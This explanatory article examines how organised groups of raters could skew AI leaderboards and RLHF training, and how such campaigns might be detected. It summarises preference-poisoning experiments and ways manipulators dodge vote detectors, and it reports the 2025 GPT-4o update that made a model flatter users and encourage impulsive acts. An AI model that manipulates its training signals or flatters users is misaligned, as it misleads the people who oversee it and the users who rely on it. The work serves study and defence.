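# Detecting coordinated ideological campaigns in public AI feedback

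## Public feedback on AI systems and the people who give it

Public feedback on AI systems consists of the ratings, votes, comments and survey answers that developers and platforms collect from people outside the company. They use it to train models, rank them against rivals or revise the rules they should follow. Anyone who gives this feedback, paid or unpaid, is a rater. Most raters presumably act alone, but people who share a political, religious or other cause can coordinate their ratings. Because collectors usually pool all the feedback they receive, an organised minority may shift the results toward its views.

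Platforms have long fought fake accounts and random clicking. Groups promoting a cause are harder to detect because their members may be real people with one account each who say exactly what they believe, so a filter for fake accounts would miss them. The pattern of their answers, the overlap in what they rate, or the hours when they rate it might still reveal the group. Much of the evidence on how well such clues work comes from review sites, paid crowd work and social media, and it only partly applies to AI training.

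### Where the public gives its feedback

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers are the feedback channel most people know, and an episode at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how these ratings can be used in training. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

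User feedback also played a part in the decision to launch the model. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing model. In this case the users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI launched it although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Nobody had organised those users, but a mild taste for agreeable answers, shared by many people, probably contributed to the change in the model.

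Public leaderboards collect a different kind of judgment. On Arena, a website that ranks AI models, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them. The site then reveals the names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, and that visitors may vote as often as they like. Arena waits for a model's score to settle before it lists the model, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. (How many votes a group would need to move a model up the list is a matter for the next section.)

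People also rate text that AI systems have written for publication. The largest current example may be Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers attach short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the corrections. X now lets AI systems write notes too. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4 per cent of all notes. Of the AI notes, 18.0 per cent received the "helpful" status that makes a note visible under the post, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes. Human raters decide which notes receive that status, so a group could try to bury or promote an AI's statements on a topic by coordinating its ratings.

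AI companies also consult the public on the rules their models should follow. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and rewrote it on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. Other consultations have used invited samples. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, who each reviewed between five and twenty prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own, and published the outcome as *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).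 An organised group can answer an open call with as many people as it can gather, but it has far less chance of filling a sample that somebody else picks.

The 2025 exercise also gives a hint of where a campaign would focus. Participants' rankings agreed with OpenAI's existing rules about 80 per cent of the time, as judged by a model the company had told to apply them. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

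### From a rating to a changed system

The basic unit in most of these systems is the preference pair: two AI answers to one prompt, with a record of which the rater preferred. A single pair shows very little. To get a ranking out of thousands of them, Arena and many others use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. It gives every competitor a score and ties the scores to votes by one formula. If A has score a and B has score b, then

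P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Equal scores give each model a 0.5 probability of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Software then searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 600 of 1,000 votes, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 600/400, or about 0.41. With hundreds of models, the scores depend on one another, because a vote between A and B also affects the estimates for every model that has been compared with either.

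The formula has no term for the rater, so it produces the same scores whether a given set of a thousand votes comes from strangers or from one mailing list. Any protection a leaderboard has against organised voting must come from other measures, such as limits on accounts, checks on the votes before the calculation, or a different formula.

For a leaderboard the process ends there, with one number per model. Training goes further. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the usual three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

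1. The developer fine-tunes a language model on selected prompts with good answers.
2. Raters compare answers, and the developer uses the preference pairs to train a reward model. This is a second model that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y).
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty (the "KL penalty", after a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) keeps the language model from drifting too far from its first-stage version.

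The second stage uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the scores of the two answers in place of a and b. Training typically lowers the sum of −log P over all recorded pairs, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the answer the rater chose. A pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if P is 0.9. If P is 0.1, the pair adds about 2.3, and training pushes the scores towards the rater's choice.

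Unlike a leaderboard, a reward model has to score answers that no human has rated, which it does by generalising from those that humans did rate. If members of a campaign vote consistently on a few hundred prompts about immigration, their preferences can affect the scores of answers to immigration questions that none of them saw, and perhaps to questions on related subjects. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer instead of comparing two, but a developer can still turn it into a reward, for instance by training a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up.

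The standard argument for pooling many raters is that their errors cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this holds if the errors are independent and centred on a stable preference, but fails if many raters lean the same way at once. They suspect that annotators who work under the same stressful conditions may drift in the same direction without communicating, for reasons unrelated to politics. They present this as a hypothesis and plan to test it, so it isn't evidence that such drift is common. It does give a possible reason, other than coordination, for ratings to move together. When ratings move together, a hundred raters provide less information than a hundred independent ones would.

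OpenAI has directly confirmed that it used ChatGPT's thumbs ratings in training. It did so in its account of the April 2025 update and in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which described user signals such as thumbs as something the company uses to teach its models how to apply its principles. These statements don't establish whether OpenAI still does this or whether other developers do.

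Arena uses votes mainly to rank models, but public feedback can also affect the models themselves. Arena tests unreleased models for their makers and shares the conversation data "to help them improve their models", and each company decides how to use the data. The makers also see the private scores of several variants and can release the one voters preferred, so votes can influence which model is released even if they aren't used to train it.

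The evidence on Community Notes is mostly about intentions. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposes using raters' feedback to improve the AI writers and calls the method "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback". When X began a trial of notes that an AI drafts and people refine, its representative described continuous learning from community feedback as one of the benefits, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). Neither source reports a finished training run.

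Public consultations can change models by changing the written rules used to train them. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec and evaluates them against it, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes many changes since the first version to public feedback. Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), states that it plays "a crucial role" in training. But people review the proposals first. After the 2025 consultation, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. A campaign would have to persuade or fool a reviewer who can read its arguments, whereas nobody reviews each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Some public input may never be used in training. Anthropic, for example, repeatedly surveys the general public and describes the survey's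 purpose as tracking how attitudes to AI change.

Companies commonly buy preference pairs from paid annotators, often through crowd-work platforms or contractors. This large source of pairs is barely open to the public, so a campaign could enter it only by getting its members hired. An outside researcher might have trouble finding such a campaign, because the RLHF datasets available for analysis often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the raters, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note.

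### Kinds of rater

A bloc is a group of raters who rate the same items in the same direction, whatever the reason. Blocs arise in several ways, most of which can be distinguished by whether the raters coordinated and whether their ratings are sincere.

| Rater | Did they coordinate? | Do they mean what they say? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent honest rater | No | Yes |
| Like-minded community | No; shared beliefs or sources produce the agreement | Yes |
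| Sincere campaign | Yes | Yes |
| Low-effort or copying worker | Usually not, though copied answers match | No |
| Paid manipulator | Yes, through whoever pays | No, except by accident |
| Sybil operator | One person or organisation runs all the accounts | Perhaps about the item, but not about who is speaking |
| Sincere members with a hidden organiser | Yes, though members may not know by whom | The members do; the organiser may not |

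A spammer is a rater whose answers express no judgment, because they are random, copied or paid for. Sybil accounts are several accounts that one person or organisation controls and presents as different people. The operator may honestly hold the opinion these accounts express, but misrepresents how many people hold it.

The sincere campaign is hard to classify because the answer to both questions is yes. A test of sincerity will group it with ordinary honest raters, while a test of coordination will group it with paid manipulators. The case in the last row of the table is even harder. Members of an advocacy group might rate chatbot answers honestly while a company or government they have never heard of chooses which prompts reach them. The manipulation is in the choice of prompts, so interviewing members about their views would not reveal it.

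### The Digg Patriots

Digg was a social news site whose users submitted links and voted to "digg" them up or "bury" them. An algorithm combined the votes with recency and comment activity into a ranking that about 30 million people saw each month. In May 2009 some conservative users founded a mailing list called the Digg Patriots, which had about 100 members according to GEM.wiki's *Digg Patriots*. Someone leaked the list's emails in August 2010. Peterson's *Bury Until They Change Their Ways* examines nearly 13,000 of them, covering 11 months, and provides an unusually full record of a rating campaign from the inside.

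When a member spotted a new link that looked liberal, they forwarded it to the whole list with a synopsis and an urgent call to bury it. Members promoted conservative links, especially those from fellow members. The emails contain almost 7,000 targeted links, which Peterson thinks drastically understates the activity. One member alone dugg 76,000 links between April 2009 and August 2010, or roughly 150 a day. Members also learned that even angry comments helped a story rise, so they kept silent under liberal stories and baited liberals into arguing under conservative ones.

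Judging by the emails, most of this came from conviction. Members believed that liberals outnumbered them on Digg and that a site that only counted independent votes would always reproduce the majority's politics. In October 2009, one member asked the list whether being outnumbered made their conduct right, and decided that it did. Peterson calls the group censors but acknowledges that one could also see them as a minority running a get-out-the-vote drive.

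The 2010 exposé on the news site AlterNet, however, also accused the group of running multiple accounts, which would make some of the votes Sybil votes. And believing in a cause is different from judging an item honestly. One member wrote, with a smiley, that he would keep burying opponents' submissions until they became conservatives. The equivalent in AI feedback would be a rater who marks the more accurate of two answers as worse because it helps the other side. Such a rater sincerely holds a political view but misreports which answer is better, and so falls outside the definition of a sincere campaign. Real groups probably produce both sincere and insincere ratings, sometimes from the same person.

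The Patriots also cultivated "mutuals", unaffiliated users who would digg their submissions early and reliably in exchange for the same favour, and dropped those who were slow. They ignored politics when choosing mutuals; one member said he looked only at a user's statistics. The mutuals were trading votes, so they do not quite match the sincere members in the table's last row. But they show how a small core can direct votes from people who never joined its cause. Anyone who looked only at the votes would have seen a bloc much larger than the mailing list.

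Not all of this would transfer to AI feedback. The Patriots' main tool was a link to the item they wanted votes on, which would work much the same way for a note on X or a consultation form. On Arena, nobody can choose which two anonymous models will appear, so a group would have to agree on prompts and on the kind of answer to favour. In a chatbot, each user sees a private conversation, so a group would need to share prompts there too.

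After the leak, the coordination was hard to dispute, but people still argued about whether it was wrong. The Next Web's *Conservative Activists Infect Digg Using Massive Bury Brigade* (2010) accused the group of breaking Digg's terms of service. Within days Digg was investigating, according to FutureFive New Zealand's *Digg investigates censorship claim* (2010). Peterson thought that readers' verdicts depended mostly on how they believed such sites should work.

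Whether raters coordinated is a separate question from whether they did anything wrong. The first is a question of fact, and data can make the answer more or less probable. The second is a moral question with its own literature, and no pattern in the ratings can answer it. It depends on what the collector asked for, what the rules forbid and what organised raters owe to everyone else. A union that urges its members to answer OpenAI's open call on the Model Spec has coordinated, but it has also done what the company invited the public to do. In detection, a false positive is an honest, independent rater whom a detector flags as part of a campaign. Members of like-minded communities run the greatest risk of being wrongly flagged, since their ratings may look just like those of people who coordinated.

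## How far a coordinated minority can shift a model or a ranking

Suppose that two AI models, A and B, are equally good and that independent raters split their votes evenly between them. A bloc then joins in. It casts 10 per cent of all the votes, and every one goes to A. A's share of the total becomes

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

A's lead in Bradley-Terry score (the log-odds that A beats B) is now ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Arena shows its scores on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a Bradley-Terry gap of 1 equals about 174 points. So A leads by about 35 points, although it is no better than B.

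| Bloc's share of votes | A's share of votes | Shift in log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.02 | 3 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 17 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 70 |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a general form of this calculation, in which a share f of ratings with a bias δ shifts the pooled signal by f × δ. In the example, f is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, because the bloc picks A every time instead of half the time. If its members picked A 70 per cent of the time, δ would be 0.2 and the result would move by only 2 percentage points.

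Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem if the bloc keeps its share of them. In an even contest with 1,000 votes, chance alone will usually move A's share no more than about 3 points from 50 per cent. With 100,000 votes, that margin falls to about 0.3 points, but the bloc still shifts the result by 5 points.

A bloc needs a smaller share of the votes to change the result when the contest is close. If independent raters prefer B to A by 55 to 45, a bloc voting for A needs about 9 per cent of all votes to force a tie. If they prefer B by 60 to 40, it needs about 17 per cent.

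Part of the shift from a sincere campaign is legitimate, since its members are entitled to their opinions. Suppose 4 per cent of the public always prefers A and everyone else splits evenly. If everyone votes at the same rate, A gets 52 per cent, which matches public opinion. If organisers persuade the 4 per cent to vote three times as often as everyone else, that group casts 11 per cent of the votes and A gets almost 56 per cent, so only about 4 points of A's share come from the organising.

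### Concentrating on a few items

Organisers can also tell members where to vote. Suppose that 2 per cent of raters belong to a bloc, and that all raters cast the same number of votes. The bloc spends all its votes on 5 per cent of the items, while everyone else spreads theirs evenly. The bloc's share of the votes on the targeted items is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29.

If the members spread their votes like everyone else, they would move an even contest by 1 percentage point, or about 7 Elo points. By concentrating their votes on the targeted items, they move an even contest there by more than 14 percentage points, or about 104 Elo points. If they narrow their target to 2 per cent of the items, they cast about half the votes on those items. A bloc can roughly match everyone else combined on a set of items if that set's share of all items is no larger than the bloc's share of the raters.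 A developer who looked only at the average over all items would hardly notice the shift.

This only works if raters choose what they rate. Chatbot users and people who answer an open consultation do, but people assigned a fixed set of questions don't. Arena is in between, because visitors write their own prompts but can't choose the models.

### How many votes it takes to move a model on a leaderboard

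In January 2025, two research teams estimated how many votes a manipulator would need to shift a model's ranking on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Both ran simulations on historical votes rather than testing the live site. Both also assumed that the manipulator wants a particular model to rise or fall, an aim that is more commercial than ideological.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with Arena's developers, used 1.67 million votes from about 477,000 users. Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. Pushing the leader down to second took 557, and lifting the second model to first took 696. The other two moves took 1,236 and 3,125 votes, the latter to push down a model that already had 77,509 votes, far more than its neighbours. Lifting the fifth model to first took 3,127 votes,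 while lifting a model from 129th to 125th took 381.

The average user in this dataset cast 3.5 votes, so about 160 ordinary users would cast 557 votes. Because Arena picks the models at random, though, the simulated manipulator had to submit about 35,000 prompts to get 557 useful votes, or 70 prompts each for 500 volunteers. That is a lot to ask, but some volunteers will do more. One of the Digg Patriots averaged about 150 votes a day for more than a year.

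The study also gives a formula for what an attack would cost:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per action) + preparation.

Here N is the number of actions, m is the number each account can make, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the site had no defences, one account would be enough, and the researchers estimate the total cost at no more than about $440, almost all of it for preparation. Login requirements and rate limits raise the first term, and puzzles that screen out bots raise the second.

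These defences may do little against a sincere campaign. Under the formula, with a limit of 50 actions per account, 35,000 prompts require 700 accounts. A Sybil operator has to create or buy those accounts, whereas a movement with 700 willing members already has them and doesn't have to pay its members. The researchers thought it almost infeasible to stop a manipulator with enough money to hire many real users.

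Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a few hundred votes could be enough to raise a model's rank. They used about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. Because the models' Bradley-Terry scores are linked, they could also raise a target model by manipulating votes between other models. In an idealised test with 20,000 extra votes, manipulating every vote raised the target models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when only votes on the target itself were manipulated.

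Honest votes did little to offset the coordinated ones. In one test, 100,000 other votes arriving during the campaign reduced the gain by at most one place. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results, which cut one model's gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. Such a filter would presumably also discard honest votes from people with unusual tastes.

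A place on a leaderboard can mean very little, because a few votes can decide it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes would change the top model. The second-placed model had lost those two comparisons to models ranked 43rd and 45th. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched the finished data for the most influential votes, which no campaign can do in advance. The problem also occurs outside AI, since removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games would change the top team in a similar ranking of the NBA.

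The leading models had almost the same score, so a small change in the votes could reorder them. A ranking based on expert judgments of 80 carefully designed questions was much more stable, and Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 judgments to change the leader. A group may therefore need few votes to move a close contender into first place, but it needs many more to make a mediocre model look excellent.

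### What Arena has changed

When the January 2025 studies appeared, Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and further bot tests. Its best-known reforms since then concern the companies that make the models. In 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to appeal to human voters. That version ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, but the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Arena was also criticized for letting companies test several private variants of a model. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site, then called LMArena, promised to state explicitly that every company may do this and to mark retired models more clearly.

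Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats a model's score as preliminary if the votes came in before the model's public release, until enough fresh votes have arrived. A company must also confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. Arena says it may adjust how often a model appears for the sake of "leaderboard integrity", and it reweights the votes so these adjustments don't distort the scores.

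Reweighting corrects for which models were compared, but not for who voted. The policy doesn't describe any screening of voters, and Arena still invites people in its FAQ to vote as much as they like. Arena may well run undisclosed checks, but its published rules would do more to stop another Llama 4 episode than to stop an organised group of real voters.

### Slanted feedback in training

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment on training. The manipulator, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and rate the answers, not edit them. The researchers mixed the slanted ratings into a standard feedback dataset and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the result. They then counted how often the model picked the manipulator's preferred option on multiple-choice questions.

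| What the slanted ratings favoured | Slanted examples | How often the model picked it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that an invented animal exists | 200 of 2,000 | 5% before, 51–65% after |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 34% before, 81% after |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary examples | 34% before, 73% after |
| Insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% after |

The model's results on a test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have seen nothing wrong.

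With the amounts of slanted feedback in the table, the model didn't repeat the false claims when it answered open-ended questions. Even in a preliminary run where slanted feedback made up half of 10,000 examples, false content appeared in only 16 per cent of answers. The insecure code, however, appeared in 60 per cent of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already does sometimes than to teach it a new fact.

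If they are right, the code result may be the better guide to ideological campaigns. A chatbot can already argue either side of most political questions, so a campaign only has to make one side more likely, though the experiment didn't test this.

The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When the team switched to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, they reported 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open answers. These effects look much smaller than the earlier ones, although the team calls them comparable.

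The third row of the table is the most worrying, because the slanted examples made up only about 1 per cent of the data. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of slanted examples matters more than their share. They attribute this to the slanted examples all pushing the model the same way, while ordinary feedback is about other things and so doesn't counteract them. That is plausible for an obscure claim about the stock market. But on abortion or immigration, plenty of other users will also rate answers, and many of them will disagree with the campaign. A group would probably get further with a narrow question that few outsiders ask about, which is another example of the concentration effect.

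In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3 per cent of a preference dataset so that the preferred answers mentioned a chosen subject, such as Donald Trump or immigration, and trained 22 models on the dataset. Averaged over two political and two commercial subjects, the rise in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point to about 82 across models. Larger models were not reliably safer, and similar models could differ widely. Mentions of immigration rose by 64 points in Llama 3 8B but by less than 1 point in Llama 3.1 8B.

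These results are weaker evidence about campaigns than the choice of subjects suggests. Mentions of Trump rose when the user's question contained a phrase that the researchers had planted in the altered data. Without the phrase, most of the models behaved almost normally. The researchers also rewrote answers, which a rater can't do, and they counted mentions of Trump, not praise or criticism of him. The main lesson that applies to campaigns is that one model's resistance is weak evidence that another will resist.

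Raters can also teach a model a bias without intending to. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), raters preferred answers with a particular bias because those answers tended to be of higher quality, but the reward model learned to favour the bias itself. It scored the biased answer higher on 76.9 per cent of 1,000 new prompts. A campaign whose members praise well-written answers from their own side might have a similar effect, even if each rating is defensible.

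None of these experiments used raters who sincerely held a political view and rated accordingly. The raters were simulated, or the bias had another source, and most of the manipulated models were small by today's standards.

### Why leaderboard figures don't carry over to training

Leaderboards and training use votes differently, so the thousand or so votes that move a model on Arena can't be used to estimate how many ratings would shift a model in training. On a leaderboard, each vote changes the estimate for a named model, and a tiny change can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. A reward model has no such ranking, and a campaign's ratings matter only to the extent that the reward model generalises from them to new answers.

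Training can make a small tilt larger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how a systematic bias in people's comparisons becomes a bias in the reward, which further training can then amplify. A standard formula gives a sense of scale. If training runs to its theoretical optimum, then

new odds = old odds × exp(d/β),

where the odds are those of giving one answer instead of another, d is the difference between their rewards, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Take the bloc with 10 per cent of the votes, which created a gap of 0.20 between two equally good answers. If β is 1, the model gives the bloc's preferred answer 55 per cent of the time, the same as its share of the votes. If β is 0.1, it gives that answer 88 per cent of the time.

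Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and a developer may stop well short of it. Some evidence also suggests that a small tilt in the reward model doesn't carry over to the language model. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the language model changed only when the reward model scored the manipulated answer above the originally preferred one at least 82.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary answers differ in quality, and a slight political tilt may be too weak to outweigh those differences.

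Developers can dilute user feedback as well. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a Meta system that combined three reward models: one trained on chatbot users' heart-shaped "Love" reactions, one trained on expert annotators' preference pairs, and one trained to penalise harmful answers. A bloc of users could influence only the first, which had little protection of its own. Meta's researchers tried filtering out reactions that rewarded unsafe answers, but saw only marginal improvement and kept them in.

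The same bloc might have more effect in training than on a leaderboard, or almost none, depending on the penalty, the other reward signals and how many outsiders rate the same topics. Companies rarely publish these details. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that researchers have not yet measured the size of such effects in real RLHF systems.

### Confirmed cases

None of the studies or incidents described here documents an ideological campaign against an AI feedback programme. In January 2025, Arena's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate their leaderboard. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to appeal to voters, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update involved feedback from unorganised users.

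This is weak evidence that no such campaign has taken place. The operators' statement is almost two years old and covers one site, and the operators would have had trouble recognising a group of real people who voted as they believed. Outsiders have even less evidence about thumbs ratings, because they can't see who rated what and a company that found a campaign would have no obvious reason to announce it.

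## Comparing raters' answers

A campaign changes a model or a ranking only through its members' ratings, so those ratings are an obvious place to look for it. A detector can compare each rater's answers with the crowd's, or compare individual raters' answers with one another. Both methods need a record of who gave which rating, which a company can keep if it collects feedback through user accounts.

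### One rater against the crowd

The research team that estimated how many votes a manipulator would need on Arena also proposed a test for catching one, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The test measures how surprising a person's votes would be if that person had the same preferences as everybody else:

1. Past votes give the probability that a normal user would cast each vote.
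2. Multiplying the probabilities of the votes the person actually cast gives their likelihood, L.
3. The test statistic is T = −2 ln L, which grows as the votes become more surprising.
4. A computer simulates many normal users and calculates T for each. The p-value is the share of simulated users whose T is at least as high as the real person's. If it is below 0.01, the test flags the person.

In ten comparisons where 80 per cent of past voters chose the same model, someone who sides with the majority eight times has a T of about 10, which is ordinary. Someone who sides with the minority six times has a T of about 21. Only 0.6 per cent of normal users would score that high, so the test flags this person. It would not flag someone with five minority votes, since about 3 per cent of normal users would cast at least that many. By design, the test can also flag up to 1 per cent of honest voters,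 which is about 4,800 of the 477,000 users in the Arena data.

The researchers tried the test on two simulated manipulators that voted for their target model whenever they recognised it. When the target was absent, one voted at random, which made it detectable, while the other followed the public ranking and easily evaded detection. Following the ranking sacrifices little influence, because the target was absent from about 98 per cent of the comparisons in the team's simulation. Min and colleagues reran the test against one of their own strategies and found that making about a fifth of the votes look normal cut the detection rate to 20 per cent and reduced the manipulator's gain in rank by less than 15 per cent.

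Arena could respond by adding random noise to the models' scores before publishing the ranking, while keeping the true scores private. A manipulator who copied the published order would then vote in line with the noisy scores, and Arena could check whether the votes fit those scores better than the true ones. More noise makes imitators easier to detect, but it puts more models in the wrong place on a list that readers rely on. The method also wouldn't expose people who vote as they believe, because they don't need to copy the ranking.

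Tests of this kind have had some success with real users. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that described the site's methods, tried an earlier version on 25 normal users and 25 whom the researchers had picked out for repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as typing "hi" 100 times. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one of the normal ones. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for judging AI answers based on scientific literature, adopted the same method. In *3D Arena* (2025), Ebert applied a much stricter cut-off of 0.00001 to a site that ranks generators of 3D models, and flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts. The test can't show why those accounts voted unusually.

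The likelihood test assumes that "benign users will show similar model preferences". That may be reasonable for computer code, where most people prefer the program that works. But even on a general leaderboard, some honest votes depend on taste. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) calls these votes "arbitrary" and treats them separately from careless and hostile ones.

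The assumption fails badly on political questions. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer one kind of answer about immigration and 30 per cent prefer another. An honest member of the minority who votes consistently has a p-value of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.008 after four votes, so the test flags them. With a cut-off as strict as Ebert's, it would flag them after ten. The test wouldn't flag a campaign for the majority view even if all its members voted identically, because their votes are the most likely ones. If the public splits evenly, every sequence of votes is equally likely, so everyone has the same T and the test can't flag anybody.

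### Raters against each other

Comparing raters in pairs avoids treating the majority as the standard. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) presents FINDCOLLUDERS, an algorithm that compares paid workers in pairs to find those who share answers to save effort. These workers want the money and don't care how the items score. One member of a group rates the items, and the others copy the ratings with small changes to make the match less obvious.

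The algorithm first subtracts each item's mean from its ratings, so that two people don't look alike merely because both liked a popular product. For every pair of raters it then computes the cosine similarity of what is left:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two raters' deviations from the mean on item i. The result is 1 if the raters deviate in exactly the same pattern, around 0 if their deviations are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The algorithm flags any pair above 0.85.

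KhudaBukhsh and colleagues had an unusually good dataset for testing this, because 36 of the 123 participants later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven. The participants had rated products for an e-commerce company on 20 tasks, using a scale from 1 to 10. The algorithm found 94.7 per cent of the colluders, and 85.7 per cent of the people it flagged had colluded. These percentages fit 36 correct flags, 6 false ones and 2 misses, which makes 38 colluders, two more than the paper's count of confessions. On those figures, the algorithm flagged about 7 per cent of the participants counted as honest, though some of them may have colluded without confessing.

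Detection also improved the product scores. Collusion had shifted the mean rating by at least 5.3 per cent on half of the tasks. When the researchers counted each detected group as a single rater, the median shift fell to 0.7 per cent.

The paper prints a small piece of the data, in which P3, P4 and P5 colluded and P1 and P2 did not:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (honest) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
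| P2 (honest) | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| P3 (colluder) | 4 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| P4 (colluder) | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| P5 (colluder) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The damage is easiest to see in T5. If the three colluders count as one rater, T5's mean is (2 + 3 + 5)/3, or about 3.3. If they count separately, the mean is 4.0.

Finding the colluders from these five tasks is harder. The task means are 4.8, 8.0, 4.4, 4.4 and 4.0. Subtracting them turns P3's ratings into (−0.8, 1, −1.4, −1.4, 1) and P4's into (1.2, 0, −1.4, −2.4, 1). Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding up the products gives 5.36, so

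similarity = 5.36 / (2.56 × 3.19) ≈ 0.66.

That is well below 0.85, so the algorithm would miss the pair. It would also miss P3 and P5 (0.21) and P4 and P5 (0.15). P5 is closer to the honest P2 (0.17) than to P4, a fellow colluder.

The full dataset had four times as many tasks, which matters because the algorithm needed about 25 tasks per person to reach 99 per cent accuracy in simulations. Most people who give feedback on AI complete far fewer. The average Arena user casts 3.5 votes.

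KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that "people with extremely similar preferences may lead to false positives". They think the risk is small because their colluders agreed about many very different products, and two people who like the same phone will probably disagree about something else. More ratings of unrelated products should therefore separate copying from similar taste.

This doesn't work for politics, because a person's opinions on different political questions tend to go together. Two honest strangers on the same side might each give their side's answer 97 per cent of the time to questions that divide the public evenly. If one side's answer counts as 1 and the other's as −1, their expected similarity is (0.97 − 0.03)², or about 0.88, which is above the threshold. Asking more questions would bring the measured similarity closer to 0.88, making the false positive more certain. Partisans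 who follow their side 90 per cent of the time would score about 0.64 and fall below the threshold.

The simulations couldn't have revealed this problem. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues generated each rater's opinions of different items independently, so their simulated crowd contained no like-minded communities.

### Allowing for viewpoint

To separate coordination from shared politics, a detector needs a prediction of how each person would have rated an item anyway. A model from Community Notes, which was originally called Birdwatch, could supply one. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating as

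rating = overall mean + rater leniency + item quality + (rater viewpoint × item viewpoint).

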